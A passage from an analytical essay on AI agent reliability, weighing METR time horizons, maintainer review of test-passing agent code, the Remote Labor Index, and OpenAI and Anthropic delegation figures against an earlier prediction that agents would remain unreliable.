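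Differences in how people estimate task length could explain much of the remaining gap. METR's human times come from newcomers to a project, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their code well, a 12-minute task by OpenAI's estimate might be a task of one to three and a half hours in METR's tests. This adjustment alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to about 2- to 7-fold.

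Naam is right that nobody should read a METR horizon as the length of job an agent can do unattended in an office, but the size of his ratios is much less certain. The mistake is treating an hour of a newcomer's work as equal to an hour of an experienced employee's. His ratios don't show that METR's measurements are wrong.

### Work that somebody would accept

Code can pass every test and still be unusable, because tests check what a program does, not whether other people can maintain it. METR studied this in August 2025 with 18 tasks from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions METR checked by hand was ready to use. The typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. These faults are different from cheating, since the code did what it was meant to do.

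In March 2026, METR reported a larger study in which maintainers reviewed agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for their rejecting some good human work too. An agent that passes the tests on 70% of problems might therefore produce acceptable code for only about 35%. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after criticism, which human programmers normally do. Newer agents that receive a reviewer's comments should do better, though a person is then supervising the work again.

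Agents did worse outside software. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested them on freelance projects that people had been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

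This is strong evidence that the agents of 2025 could not replace freelancers, but it doesn't isolate reliability. An agent that fails a video project every time because it uses the software badly lacks capability rather than consistency. Many of the projects also required agents to judge how their own work looked, which depends on reading images, and mistakes in reading images caused most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam. The result is also over a year old, and scores on computer use have risen a lot since.

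### Why unreliable agents get so much work

OpenAI's researchers give agents a lot of work despite these failure rates. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, and the median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that agents can be useful before they are reliable.

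Whether delegating a task to an agent saves time depends on how long the result takes to check. Suppose that a task would take a person three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the person does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails. On average the agent saves 0.46 × 3, or about 1.4 hours, minus the time spent on checking. The person gains more than an hour if a check takes 15 minutes, but loses about seven minutes if it takes an hour and a half. People can therefore save time by delegating work with good tests long before an agent can be left alone with it, but not by delegating work they have to read closely.

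This arithmetic assumes that the check catches every failure. A bad result that gets through may do harm that far outweighs the three hours. Researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment, a weakness METR also saw when it asked models to design evaluations. Such faults take longer to spot than a crash.

Anthropic's figures also show people using agents more while still supervising them. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on ratings by Claude.

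### The verdict on reliability

The prediction still holds for the level of reliability. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them, far below the 80% threshold. They narrowly missed the threshold even at watching training runs, one of the things they did best. OpenAI's data suggest that agents reach 80% only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Impossible requests may have lowered these numbers, but they would have to make up more than 40% of the two-to-four-hour tasks to explain the whole shortfall.

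The prediction was wrong if it meant that reliability would not improve. Unaided success on the longer tasks at OpenAI rose from 13% to 35% in seven months. Changes in delegation may explain part of that rise, but results on fixed tests also improved. On Humanity's First Exam, the share of families that OpenAI's best model failed to answer perfectly fell from 16.6% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to 7.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The margins of error for these two results overlap, but the gap between the weaker models and the newest ones is much larger.

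The evidence is less clear on whether reliability improves more slowly than average performance. It has improved more slowly on tests of agents, and the rough calculation from OpenAI's figures suggests the same, since the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon may hardly have grown. If that pattern continues, agents will sometimes complete a month's work well before they can reliably complete a day's work.

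Training probably accounts for most of the improvement on single questions, since the models in Kelly and colleagues' test had no tools or scaffold. That would fit Yue and colleagues' experiments, in which RL mainly made a model more likely to succeed on each attempt. On OpenAI's internal tasks, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models rather than from better scaffolds and more experienced users.

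Marcus proposed that hallucination, weak common sense and unsound reasoning make agents unreliable. His explanation cannot be checked against real work, because nobody has published a breakdown of why delegated tasks fail. On Humanity's First Exam, most errors came from misreading images, which was not on his list. In another 8% of wrong answers, a model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, which is much closer to the causes he proposed.
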